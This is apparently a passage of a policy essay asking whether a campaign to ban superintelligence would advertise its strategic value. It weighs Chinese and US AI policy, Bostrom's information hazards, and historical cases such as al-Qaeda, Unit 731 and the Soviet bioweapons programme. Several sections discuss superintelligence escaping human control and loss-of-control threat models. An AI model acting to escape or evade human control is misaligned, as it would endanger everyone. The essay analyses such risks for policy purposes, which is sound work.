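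The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) argues that China's leaders had been moving towards AGI for years. China's 2017 AI plan already included research on "general" AI models. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a strategic lever for winning the global competition in technology, and urged scientists to explore its frontiers. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020, with support from the city and from national ministries, to build agents with core human mental abilities. Beijing, Shanghai and Anhui province later adopted their own AGI programmes. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI+" plan tied AI to national goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

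CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most were about routine applications, but CSET found enough work on possible precursors to AGI to conclude that China's claims to be pursuing it are genuine.

This is good evidence about Chinese scientists but weaker evidence about China's leaders. Jamestown says that Xi's 2018 speech presupposed AGI ambitions, although he never used the term. The passages it quotes from the AI+ plan concern AI agents, large models for scientific research and the use of AI throughout the economy. A government could want all of that and still think that machines more intelligent than people are science fiction.

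Funding also suggests that the Chinese state's commitment to AGI was limited. ChinaTalk's sceptic says that an earlier AI "megaproject" cost only $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research projects. After the Politburo's announcement, the industry ministry did include AGI in a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. Its AGI projects aimed at data centres with 1,024 chips, about 1% of the size of the 100,000-chip clusters American companies were building. The ministry turned the leaders' grand phrase into a modest programme, which is the better guide to what the state was prepared to do.

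DeepSeek's success in early 2025 gave the believer better evidence. The company's founder, who says its goal is AGI, met both Xi and the premier. Gao Wen, a scientist who had briefed Xi on AI, wrote that the world was moving from weak to strong AI and that the technology was a "strategic commanding height" in great-power competition. ChinaTalk still thought the sceptic had the stronger case on government policy, because there was no central AGI project and no clear sign that senior leaders expected AGI soon.

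Later reports agreed. In July, Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) noted that China had not officially made AGI a national goal. A Wall Street Journal report in August, summarised by the radio station WMAL (2025), said that Xi and other leaders had largely avoided the hype and were pressing companies for cheap, practical tools. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) drew the same contrast in September.

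So Beijing probably resembled the doubtful official more than the convinced one, at least about superintelligence. That makes it harder to answer the objection by saying that China already knows superintelligence's strategic value. Still, Chinese leaders had people telling them about it. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. If leaders in Beijing heard this from their own largest companies and were unmoved, a foreign campaign that also warns of disaster seems unlikely to persuade them.

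### What Washington had already announced

Some of the bluntest official promotion of AI's strategic value came from the United States, eleven months before the institute's statement. On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended above all else a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The programme would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and the Pentagon would help to give it national priority. As MeriTalk reports, the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition describes superintelligence, although the commission called it AGI.

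A Chinese official could learn more about the technology's strategic value from that recommendation than from a ban. The recommendation came from an official body, presented the technology as a prize to be won against China, and did not suggest that building it might be suicidal.

The commission's recommendation does not clearly show what the American government believed. The commission can only advise, and Congress had not created the proposed programme by October 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sought American dominance in AI generally and did not adopt the commission's idea. The recommendation is not good evidence about China either. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, by a freelance journalist who writes about the AI industry, argues that the commission called for a race based on "threadbare evidence" that China was running one.

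*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) appeared four months later. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers. They claim that governments see AI as "a means to military dominance". If that is true, the objection fails for those governments.

Hendrycks and colleagues make the claim in their summary without citing a source. They then mostly argue that superintelligence would bring dominance, which is not evidence that governments believe it would. They suggest that AI might locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that leaves an enemy unable to strike back. They write that if only one country had superintelligence, it might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. They also treat superintelligence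 as a way to speed up all later military research, so that its owner would not have to guess in advance which weapon it needed.

This document is much more likely than the institute's one-sentence statement to give defence ministries the idea of pursuing superintelligence. It says that a full-speed attempt to have AI systems improve themselves would probably lead to a loss of control, but that states would be tempted to try anyway.

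They reject a voluntary moratorium for a related reason. A pause would begin when a system showed a dangerous ability, such as hacking or acting on its own, but they write that "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities". Without verification, they argue, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would keep working itself. But an army that wants a system for hacking does not necessarily want one that can overthrow its own government, and most of the proposed bans would still allow it to buy the hacking system.

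*Superintelligence Strategy* also opposes the commission's project. A large desert compound would be visible to satellites, and China would have reason to sabotage it whether it expected the Americans to succeed or to lose control. The paper proposes instead that each power deter the other by threatening to disable any project that looks like a bid for domination. This assumes that rivals already understand the stakes, because a government that thought superintelligence was science fiction would not risk a war to stop it.

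### Chip controls and the money that followed

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. American companies lost sales in a very large market, and the US government risked retaliation. It would hardly have accepted this over a technology it considered unimportant, so a sceptical foreign official should give the restrictions more weight than statements about AI's importance.

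The controls were the closest thing to a prohibition before October 2025, although they applied only to particular countries and left everybody else free to build. If denying a state a technology makes the state want it, the controls should have had that effect on China. However, they signalled the value of advanced computing in general. They came out almost two months before ChatGPT, and an official could have explained them entirely by their relevance to weapons design, surveillance and code-breaking.

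Chinese institutions did announce large sums afterwards. In the table, the figure for American government research is from Axios and the rest are from ChinaTalk.

| Spender | Public or private | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, 2015 and 2016 | Public | Unclassified AI research | About $1bn a year |
| China's "Big Fund", third round | Mostly public | Semiconductors | $47bn |
| Bank of China, from January 2025 | Public | The whole AI industry | $140bn over five years ($28bn a year) |
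| Alibaba, from 2025 | Private | Cloud and AI hardware | $52.4bn over three years ($17.5bn a year) |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google, 2024 | Private | Capital spending, not all on AI | $206bn in one year |
| Stargate, a venture led by OpenAI and SoftBank | Private | Data centres for AI | $100bn a year intended |

China started the Big Fund in 2014, eight years before the US chip export controls. According to Kania, by 2019 China had spent heavily on chips with few results, and political tension with Washington was giving it more reason to become self-sufficient. CNAS reported the same year that Xi wanted to reduce China's dependence on imported technology. The controls very likely made self-sufficiency more urgent. But a country that loses its supplier has to find a replacement even if it has learned nothing new about the product's value. Most of the extra chip spending therefore looks like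 an effort to replace lost supply, and only the rest could be a response to what the controls signaled about the value of chips.

Analysts also disagree about whether the controls kept China from building on the American scale. Sinolytics calls chips China's greatest vulnerability. ChinaTalk's believer says that China would build giant clusters if it had the chips. The sceptic answers that China lacked conviction, because it added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them among small data centres that often stood underused. The Bank of China's money fits that reading, since it was also meant for robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and low-altitude aircraft. Three years after the controls, the costliest signal Washington had sent, China was spending heavily on chips and AI but still had no visible state programme to build superintelligence.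 A secret programme is possible, though a cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide.

### States outside the race

For other countries a ban could be real news, and the evidence about what they believed is thinner.

Russia shows that a leader's statements about AI can be a poor guide to what his country achieves. In September 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, a remark that the preface to *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) sets beside the American and Chinese plans. He was plainly describing a decisive advantage, yet eight years later no Russian company was among the leading AI developers. Either Putin did not quite mean it or his ministries could not act on it, but in both cases he did not need a ban to learn that AI had strategic value.

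Some middle powers had already invested in AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, was one of Stargate's first four investors in January 2025. Pan recalls that Japan's trade ministry set out in 1982 to build a computer that could reason and process knowledge, and had spent $850 million by 1992 without solving the main technical problems. After that failure, a petition to ban superintelligence might not be enough to persuade Japan to try again.

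Many more states had at least heard the warning by November 2023, when 28 countries, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, signed a declaration at the British summit on AI safety. It said that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm and that people might have trouble controlling them. Signing does not prove that anyone in these countries' defence ministries read the text, but the declaration told their governments about both the power and the danger of advanced AI, and stated the danger more strongly.

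The state most exposed to an advertising effect would be one that is rich and technically able, has no leading AI company of its own, and is used to treating AI as a business tool. Such a state could afford 100,000 top-end chips, which would cost about $3 billion at the prices in the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues, before buildings and electricity. It would still have to persuade the United States to let it buy them.

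A poorer state that could not build superintelligence itself would have a reason to support a ban if the campaign for it convinced that state that the technology is either decisive or uncontrollable. In the first case someone else would have the decisive advantage, and in the second someone else's mistake would be fatal everywhere.

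## Lessons from debates about attention hazards

By October 2025 most governments had at least heard of superintelligence, but a ban might still have drawn their attention to its strategic value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued years earlier that people can make a danger worse by talking about something anyone could already look up. Researchers who worry about biological weapons have debated the problem since, and critics have made a similar charge against people who warned about AI.

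### Bostrom's account

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can do harm. One is the attention hazard. There are countless ways to hurt people, and an attacker looking for the best one "faces a vast search task". If defenders keep talking about one method, they do part of the search for him. For example, if a country concentrates its defensive planning on viruses, an enemy may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. The better the planners are at finding their country's worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to the enemy.

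Discussing an idea can create an attention hazard even if the idea is already public. An idea can sit in a library among thousands of others without anyone acting on it, and more discussion makes people think of it more readily.

Ministries also have to search for technologies worth pursuing. China's industry ministry, for example, treated AGI as one of several small bets. Such a ministry might take a prominent superintelligence ban as a sign to increase that bet.

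Bostrom separates the attention hazard from several other hazards, and two of them are easy to confuse with it.

| Hazard | What the audience gains | How a superintelligence ban could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Idea hazard | An idea it did not have | An official hears for the first time that AI might surpass people |
| Attention hazard | A reason to look harder at an idea it already had | An official who thought of superintelligence as science fiction sees it in the news for weeks |
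| Signalling hazard | Knowledge of something hidden about the sender | An official sees that a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs signed, and guesses at what American generals believe |

The objection to a ban depends on signalling at least as much as on attention. The defence ministry official reads the institute's statement because it caught her attention, but she concludes that superintelligence must be powerful because of what she infers about the people who signed it.

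Bostrom's example of signalling is that serious scholars avoid subjects that attract cranks, because they are afraid of looking like cranks themselves. A similar fear of ridicule may have restrained officials who privately wanted a superintelligence programme. A campaign for prohibition with respected supporters could remove that fear, even if it changed nobody's mind about the technology.

Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire. An adversary who discovers the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. He mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. But a superintelligence ban would still let people discuss the machine it forbade them to build. His warning applies more directly to anyone who accepts the objection and asks campaigners to keep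 quiet. If that request leaked, foreign officials would learn that someone considered the subject too valuable to discuss openly.

Calling a ban an attention hazard does not show that it would do more harm than good. Bostrom says he is not trying to establish how common or serious the harms from information hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. A summary of his paper written for Convergence Analysis, a research group, points out that an information hazard is only a risk of harm, which may never happen. Judging the size of that risk requires looking at cases.

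### What drew al-Qaeda's attention

The best-known case comes from two computers that Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The seller said they came from the office of Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, quote a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent to Atef on 15 April 1999.

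Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological weapons. He observed that the enemy had been thinking about them since before the First World War. He admitted that al-Qaeda had noticed them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how simple they were to make. He also praised their destructive power and the difficulty of defending against them.

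Al-Zawahiri's message is unusually good evidence because he was writing privately to a colleague, with no foreign audience to impress, and he named the enemy's warnings as the reason for his interest. Few other cases have a decision-maker citing the warning so clearly.

It is less certain which warnings he meant. Pita and Gunaratna suggest those of William Cohen, then the US defense secretary. In November 1997, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of Cohen holding the bag was allegedly found in Afghanistan.

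Al-Qaeda's programme began in May 1999 under the code name "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. According to Pita and Gunaratna, its first specialist, a Pakistani microbiologist, complained about the lack of money and failed to get the materials he needed, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A former Malaysian army captain replaced him. The invasion of Afghanistan forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory in Kandahar in late 2001, and the Malaysian police arrested the captain that December.

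Al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack, but analysts disagree about how close it came. Pita and Gunaratna emphasise that it failed to recruit scientists with access to the right materials. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, says that the two men working on al-Qaeda's programme obtained what they needed and that only the invasion of Afghanistan stopped them. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies had estimated.

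There is also good evidence that al-Qaeda's leaders wanted weapons of mass destruction before April 1999:

- The organisation's structure from the early 1990s included a committee for such weapons, according to Pita and Gunaratna.
- Al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million in the 1990s for what it believed was uranium, as Harmouch reports. That is at least 375 times the starting budget of the biological programme.
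- George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dated the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway.
- Bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty.
- Another article from the Combating Terrorism Center says that members escalated their chemical and biological work after the move to Afghanistan in 1996, although the budget it gives is the same $2,000 to $4,000.

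*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) says that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. The evidence supports a narrower claim. Al-Qaeda already wanted to kill a great many people and was looking for a means, which is the search problem Bostrom described. The American warnings seem to have influenced its choice of weapon, but there is no sign that they created its wish for one.

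The case is less alarming for most governments because they do not aim to kill as many foreigners as possible. But they do seek military and economic advantage, and a ban on superintelligence could also direct that search.

### When silence gave the secret away

Even if warnings attract attention, saying nothing can fail to prevent it, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov showed. David Holloway recounts the episode in his history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

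In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without anything striking them. Early in 1942 Flerov, then serving in the air force near Voronezh, went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that leading American physicists, who had recently been publishing eagerly on fission, had stopped. He concluded that the work had become secret because it could lead to a bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one without delay.

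Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in the United States, spent much of 1939 and 1940 persuading colleagues to withhold papers that might help Germany. By the summer of 1940, American journals were holding such papers back.

The effect of Flerov's letter is less certain. In September 1942, five months after he wrote it, Stalin's government ordered uranium research to resume. But Soviet spies had obtained British reports on a possible bomb in the autumn of 1941, and those reports contained far more than anyone could infer from missing journal articles. Stalin may not have read the letter. Flerov's inference is therefore better evidence of what an expert can learn from a lack of publications than of what made Stalin act.

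The physicists' silence was informative because they had been publishing before. If ban campaigners had never spoken, nobody would have noticed their absence, and AI companies would still have been announcing that they meant to build superintelligence. Falling silent now would not hide much either.

A successful ban could create a silence more like the one Flerov noticed. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would restrict research as well as large training runs, so papers on making AI more capable would presumably stop appearing in the countries that joined. A foreign official might conclude that those countries had stopped the work or, as Flerov did, that they had moved it somewhere secret. She would need inspections, or some other way of checking, to tell the difference.

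### How biosecurity researchers weigh disclosure

Biologists face a version of this problem whenever a discovery could help both doctors and terrorists. Lewis and colleagues think biologists shouldn't treat it as a choice between openness and secrecy, because either can backfire. The right approach depends partly on who might misuse the information.

Some argue that researchers can share easily discovered information widely if the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, because those misusers probably know it already or would soon work it out, and everyone else benefits. But publicising even an easy discovery can be dangerous if the likely misusers are numerous and unsophisticated, since many of them would never have made it on their own.

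Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to look for possible hazards before the work begins, to ask how much the result would help good and bad people, and then to release it in the way that most disadvantages bad people. A result is more dangerous the more it adds to what is already widely available. They recommend caution when researchers can't tell how dangerous something is, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it.

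Too much caution can also do harm. In 2013 the discoverers of an apparently new toxin withheld its genetic sequence because nobody had an antidote. Withholding the sequence severely limited how many laboratories could work on one. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the original claims, including the claim that existing antidotes did not work.

Lewis and colleagues add that secrecy imposed late can be worse than none, because a public quarrel over the release of information advertises that information and shows bad actors which methods the experts fear. Press coverage can do the same. After researchers published their methods for assembling the horsepox virus, journalists spelled out the implications. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, regards that coverage as an efficient way of spreading information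 that someone might use to do harm. The paper was already public, so the coverage was close to a pure attention hazard.

Newer guidance is more specific about whom to tell. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, considers someone who finds a flaw in the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. In computer security, people who find a flaw often give the manufacturer a deadline and then publish. One US agency may publish after 45 days even if the flaw remains. Millett doubts that this suits biology, where there may never be a fix. He recommends telling the toolmakers, policymakers and security specialists who need to know, rather than announcing the flaw publicly. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) similarly proposes that institutions and journals review risky papers before submission, that publishers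 sometimes delay or remove details of methods, and that only vetted researchers see the most sensitive data.

Working scientists often do much less than this. *Unmet Expectations* (2025) found that most participating life scientists considered the risks of releasing information less than once a year, and that most had received no formal instruction on the subject.

Campaigners for a superintelligence ban can follow only some of this advice. A biologist can report a danger privately to the few people able to fix it. Campaigners can also brief a government privately, and two governments can begin talks that way, but a legislature has to debate a ban in public and voters have to know what they are supporting. Millett also mentions the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one member of a group can do something that the rest would regret. If all but one of the British parliamentarians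 who have called for a ban decided that publicity was unwise, the last one could still give an interview.

Campaigners can explain why a machine might escape human control without giving the technical details of how to build one. The drafters of a ban would find it harder to withhold such details, because a law that forbids particular lines of research has to identify them. A long public list of forbidden methods would help someone evading the ban find methods to pursue, much more than the institute's one-sentence statement does.

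### Did warnings about AI inspire the AI laboratories?

The best evidence for the objection from the history of AI concerns companies, not states. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Yudkowsky has warned for two decades that superintelligence could kill everyone. Altman credited him with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when few investors took the subject seriously, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

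Warnings about AI may have helped some of the people building it. Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, held an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke there in 2010 and used it to approach Peter Thiel, a technology investor who was funding the institute. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. Legg was aware of the warnings, and in a 2011 interview he called AI the greatest risk to humanity this century.

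OpenAI's origins fit the claim even better. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a superintelligent machine might escape control. He had earlier described attention hazards, and the book may have created one. Elon Musk recommended it that August and said that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman also recommended it, in a blog post that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. By December both men had helped found OpenAI.

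Altman accepted the warning but built anyway, because he thought somebody was bound to and preferred that it be someone he trusted. A government could reason the same way. Rendall and colleagues describe this pattern in their discussion of Aschenbrenner, in which fear of a careless rival becomes a reason to race.

Still, Altman's remark is weak evidence for how much the warnings mattered. He runs a company Yudkowsky would like to stop, and he had an obvious reason to enjoy saying that his critic had helped him. Legg had been working on general AI since about 2000, and Hassabis had wanted to build it for years before he met Thiel. In 2012 neural networks won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google, Microsoft and Baidu were soon bidding for the researchers responsible, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Those companies were responding to results and the prospect of profit,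 and they would probably have financed large AI laboratories even if nobody had written about extinction. The warnings may have brought the work forward by some years and influenced who did it. I know of no way to measure either effect from the outside, and neither side has offered one.

The early message also differed from the present one. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build superintelligence, and saw the danger only later. For years the institute hoped to work out how to make such a machine safe and then see it built. A young engineer who absorbed that message could reasonably conclude that he should help. The same organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would require him to stop. Altman's remark is therefore better evidence about the effect of urging people to build superintelligence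 carefully than about the effect of trying to prohibit it.

### How far these cases resemble a ban

Al-Qaeda was one of many groups that might have taken up biological weapons, and most such groups lack expertise. By contrast, only a few states could build superintelligence, and they employ people who read the technical literature. Under the rule Lewis and colleagues propose, telling those states that superintelligence might be powerful should do little harm, because they could easily have found it out. But they may not have done so. China had many computer scientists in 2016, yet its policymakers still changed their view of AI's importance after reading American reports.

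Cost is a bigger difference. Al-Zawahiri could act on his new interest within weeks for $4,000 or less. A cluster of 100,000 top-end chips costs about $3 billion, and a state would also need suppliers, electricity and engineers. An interested official must persuade a finance ministry, whose staff will have time to ask whether anyone could control the result. If better algorithms make superintelligence much cheaper to build, this protection will weaken and the comparison with al-Qaeda will be closer.

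The warnings also describe dangers to different people. Al-Zawahiri learned from his enemies that biological weapons were easy to make and terrible for the victims. Campaigners for a ban say that superintelligence would destroy everyone, including the state that built it. This gives officials who hear the warning a reason not to build it, though they can disbelieve that part, as Altman in effect did when he decided that his own laboratory would be more careful.

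How well known the technology already is probably matters most. Al-Zawahiri wrote as though biological weapons had been news to him, whereas the chief executives of some of the world's largest companies have been promoting superintelligence for years. Bostrom is right that a public idea can always become more salient, but further publicity adds less when a subject is already in the headlines. The comparison with al-Qaeda is closest for a rich state that has never taken superintelligence seriously and is still looking for a new technology to invest in.

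## Cases where a ban seems to have raised interest

In three well-known cases, a treaty may have made a weapon more attractive. A Japanese army doctor supposedly decided that germ weapons must be worth having because diplomats had outlawed them. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that prohibited such programmes. Critics of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty say that it made the bomb a status symbol. Each case supports the objection only if it passes the tests set out earlier: interest rose after the ban, decision-makers cited the ban, and other causes don't explain the rise equally well.

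### Ishii Shiro and the Geneva Protocol

On 17 June 1925, diplomats in Geneva signed the Geneva Protocol, an agreement against using poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare". Poland had insisted on including bacteriological weapons, according to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025). The Protocol prohibited much less than a superintelligence ban would. It belonged to the laws of war and did not stop anyone from acquiring or stockpiling the weapons (Zanders, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2026). In effect it banned only their first use, according to NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, so a government could sign it and still build a stockpile for retaliation.

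*Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (Tsuneishi, 2005) relays a claim that Ishii Shiro, then a young doctor in the Japanese army, first became convinced of the need for biological weapons when the Protocol was signed. Ishii later ran Unit 731, which developed germ weapons in occupied Manchuria and killed thousands of prisoners in experiments. The story is exactly what an objector to a ban would predict, but Tsuneishi tells it in a single sentence that begins "It is said that".

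Tsuneishi Keiichi was Japan's leading specialist on the unit, so the story deserves consideration. But he does not report who said it or when, and he gives no footnote for it, though his essay has footnotes elsewhere. Others have repeated the rumour with more confidence. Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program* states as fact that Ishii saw an opportunity in the Protocol because he believed that a weapon the whole world was willing to outlaw could help Japan expand.

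The dates are consistent with the 1925 Geneva Protocol having raised interest in biological weapons, at least for Ishii. Harris writes in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era* that by 1926 Ishii was convinced that germs were the weapon of the future. But he was also finishing a doctorate in microbiology that year, and a microbiologist with military ambitions could have had the idea without the protocol.

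The army took longer, setting up a laboratory for Ishii in Tokyo in 1932, seven years after the Protocol, and officially establishing Unit 731 in 1936. Tsuneishi gave reasons for the delay, and for its end, in his last lecture, delivered in 2022 and published after his death (常石 (2024), in *731 部隊？なぜ今？*, or "Unit 731? Why Now?").

One reason Ishii Shiro pushed for a Japanese germ weapons programme was a tour abroad. In May 1928 Endo Saburo, a Japanese officer in Paris, noted in his diary that he had met Ishii off a train at the Gare de Lyon. The army's list of officers travelling to Europe on the same ship does not include Ishii. A later commander of Unit 731 said that Ishii had simply gone, and that the army made the trip official afterwards. When Ishii came home, he told his superiors that Western countries were busy with germ weapons research and that Japan had to do the same. His argument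 relied on what rivals were doing, and it would have worked just as well without the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

The army's medical school was under pressure to shrink because ordinary universities already trained doctors. Even before Ishii made his case, the school had been considering "medical weapons" as a way to make itself indispensable. Tsuneishi thinks its heads probably backed Ishii because his project was their best defence against cuts.

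The third reason was Manchuria, which Japan seized in 1931 and 1932. Ishii wanted to experiment on people, and Tokyo was too public for that. In 1932 he went to Manchuria to study a cholera outbreak and arranged a secret unit there with Endo, by then a staff officer with the occupying army. After Japan invaded the rest of China in 1937, the army set up sister units in Beijing, Nanjing and Guangzhou, and by the end of 1939 the network had a staff of 10,045.

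Army politics helped Ishii throughout. Harris describes him as a spellbinding advocate and an ultranationalist who belonged to several of the secret societies that then had great influence over the officer corps. His patrons included a war minister and a former surgeon general, who called him "a strange one" but good at his work. With those patrons and that temperament, he might well have got his laboratory even without the Geneva Protocol.

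Other countries' programmes also suggest that states did not need a ban to become interested in biological weapons. Johnson (2021), in *A Scientific Method to the Madness of Unit 731’s Human Experimentation*, notes that Germany used germs for sabotage during the First World War, years before the Protocol. France carried out sophisticated research between the wars, and Britain, Canada and the United States had programmes before or during the Second World War. The last three mainly feared a German biological attack.

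The story about Ishii passes the timing test, but only for Ishii himself. The evidence that he cited the Protocol is hearsay, and the story fails the rival-cause test for the Japanese army. The missing document should not count too heavily against the story, because the army burned almost all of Unit 731's records as the war ended. Ishii may have concluded from the Protocol that germ weapons were valuable, or he may have wanted them already and used the Protocol to sell them to generals. Either would count as a small advertising effect, but the second is more worrying for anyone drafting a ban, because every large ministry has officials with projects to promote.

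If Ishii inferred from the Protocol that germ weapons worked, he was largely wrong. In October 1940 his men dropped plague-infected fleas on the Chinese city of Ningbo from heavy bombers flying at 200 metres. The epidemic killed 106 people, and Tsuneishi judges the attack a military failure given the risk to the aircraft. Four months later Ishii told a superior that spreading disease was harder than he had thought. In 1942 his unit spread cholera and other diseases during a campaign in Zhejiang. More than 10,000 Japanese soldiers fell ill after entering the contaminated area and over 1,700 of them died. The army's general staff lost all confidence in the weapon.

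The delegates in Geneva had outlawed something they feared and found repugnant, which is poor evidence that it would win battles. A defence ministry official who took a ban on superintelligence as evidence of its military usefulness would be making the same mistake, and could spend a great deal of money before finding out.

### The Soviet programme after 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention resembles a superintelligence ban more closely than the Protocol does, because it forbids states to develop or possess the weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. Although the Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the treaty documents, within about two years of signing its leaders had created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that secretly worked on weapons while officially making medicines. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat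 who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed more than 60,000 people at its height.

The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme, although on dates alone this case looks like the best evidence for the objection in the history of weapons. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), trace the programme to the late 1920s. Soviet interest was also visible in 1949, when a court in Khabarovsk tried twelve Japanese prisoners for their part in germ warfare. The sentences were unusually light, and Polunina (2014), in *Soviet War Crimes Policy in the Far East*, writes that the Soviets seem to have given them in exchange for data. The programme's large expansion in the 1970s still needs explaining.

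#### Did the Convention signal value?

According to the objector, the Convention persuaded Soviet leaders that germ weapons were more valuable than they had realised. This is hard to believe, because their government had been making such weapons for decades and had helped to negotiate the treaty over years of talks with the Americans and the British. Like the convinced official in the earlier example, Soviet leaders already had almost no belief in "nothing special", so the Convention could do little to change their minds.

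A better argument that the treaty made cheating more attractive doesn't depend on anyone learning anything. If every other country gives up a weapon, the one that keeps it gains an advantage it did not have before. A Soviet general could have thought germ weapons moderately useful in 1968 and very useful in 1975 because the enemy had stopped preparing for them, even if he hadn't changed his mind about what germs can do. Superintelligence would pose the same temptation more strongly if a state believed it could control the result. This drawback arises when other countries obey a ban, though, whereas the advertising effect arises when a ban is merely proposed.

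#### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating?

The second explanation starts from the opposite belief. Many people in the Soviet programme did not believe that the United States had given up biological weapons, although it had renounced them in 1969. Alibek writes in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that he and his colleagues assumed a secret American programme was still running. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he visited the American sites with a Soviet inspection team and found no sign of a weapons programme. The Convention did not provide for inspections, so for almost twenty years neither side had a good way to check.

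American intelligence may have encouraged the suspicion. In 2000 Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the FBI had used double agents to convince Moscow, falsely, that the American germ weapons programme was continuing. *Cassidy's Run*, published the same year by the journalist David Wise, describes a related operation in which an American sergeant passed Soviet intelligence misleading documents about nerve gas. It was meant to make the Soviets waste money on research that the Americans thought would fail.

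If the biological deception worked, it did advertise the weapon, but the advertising came from a government pretending to want it. It is uncertain whether the deception worked. The published Soviet record does not show that the leadership relied on it, and officials who already distrusted Washington may have needed no encouragement. The White House's AI reports also raised interest in Beijing in 2016, though they were not intended to mislead.

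A Soviet leader could not have expanded the germ weapons programme both because he believed the Americans were still building such weapons and because he believed they had stopped. Different officials may have held each belief, and a ministry asking for money could have used whichever suited its audience. But people who cite the Soviet case as proof of what bans do should say which belief they mean, because each calls for a different remedy. Inspections would have calmed a government that feared cheating, but they would have deterred a government that hoped to exploit other countries' compliance only if they were likely to catch it violating the ban.

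#### Did scientists want laboratories?

The explanation whose participants are best documented concerns Soviet biology. From the 1930s until the mid-1960s, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko suppressed genetics in the Soviet Union with support from Stalin and then Khrushchev. When he fell from power, Soviet biologists were far behind, while Western laboratories were learning to cut and join DNA. The Soviet biologists needed equipment, foreign currency and political protection, and the surest way to get all three was through the military.

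According to Alibek, Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who became vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that the new genetics could produce weapons and that the country was falling behind. Leitenberg and Zilinskas also give Ovchinnikov a leading role. His argument depended on a scientific advance that would have occurred with or without a treaty, and he would have had much the same reasons to make it if the Convention had failed.

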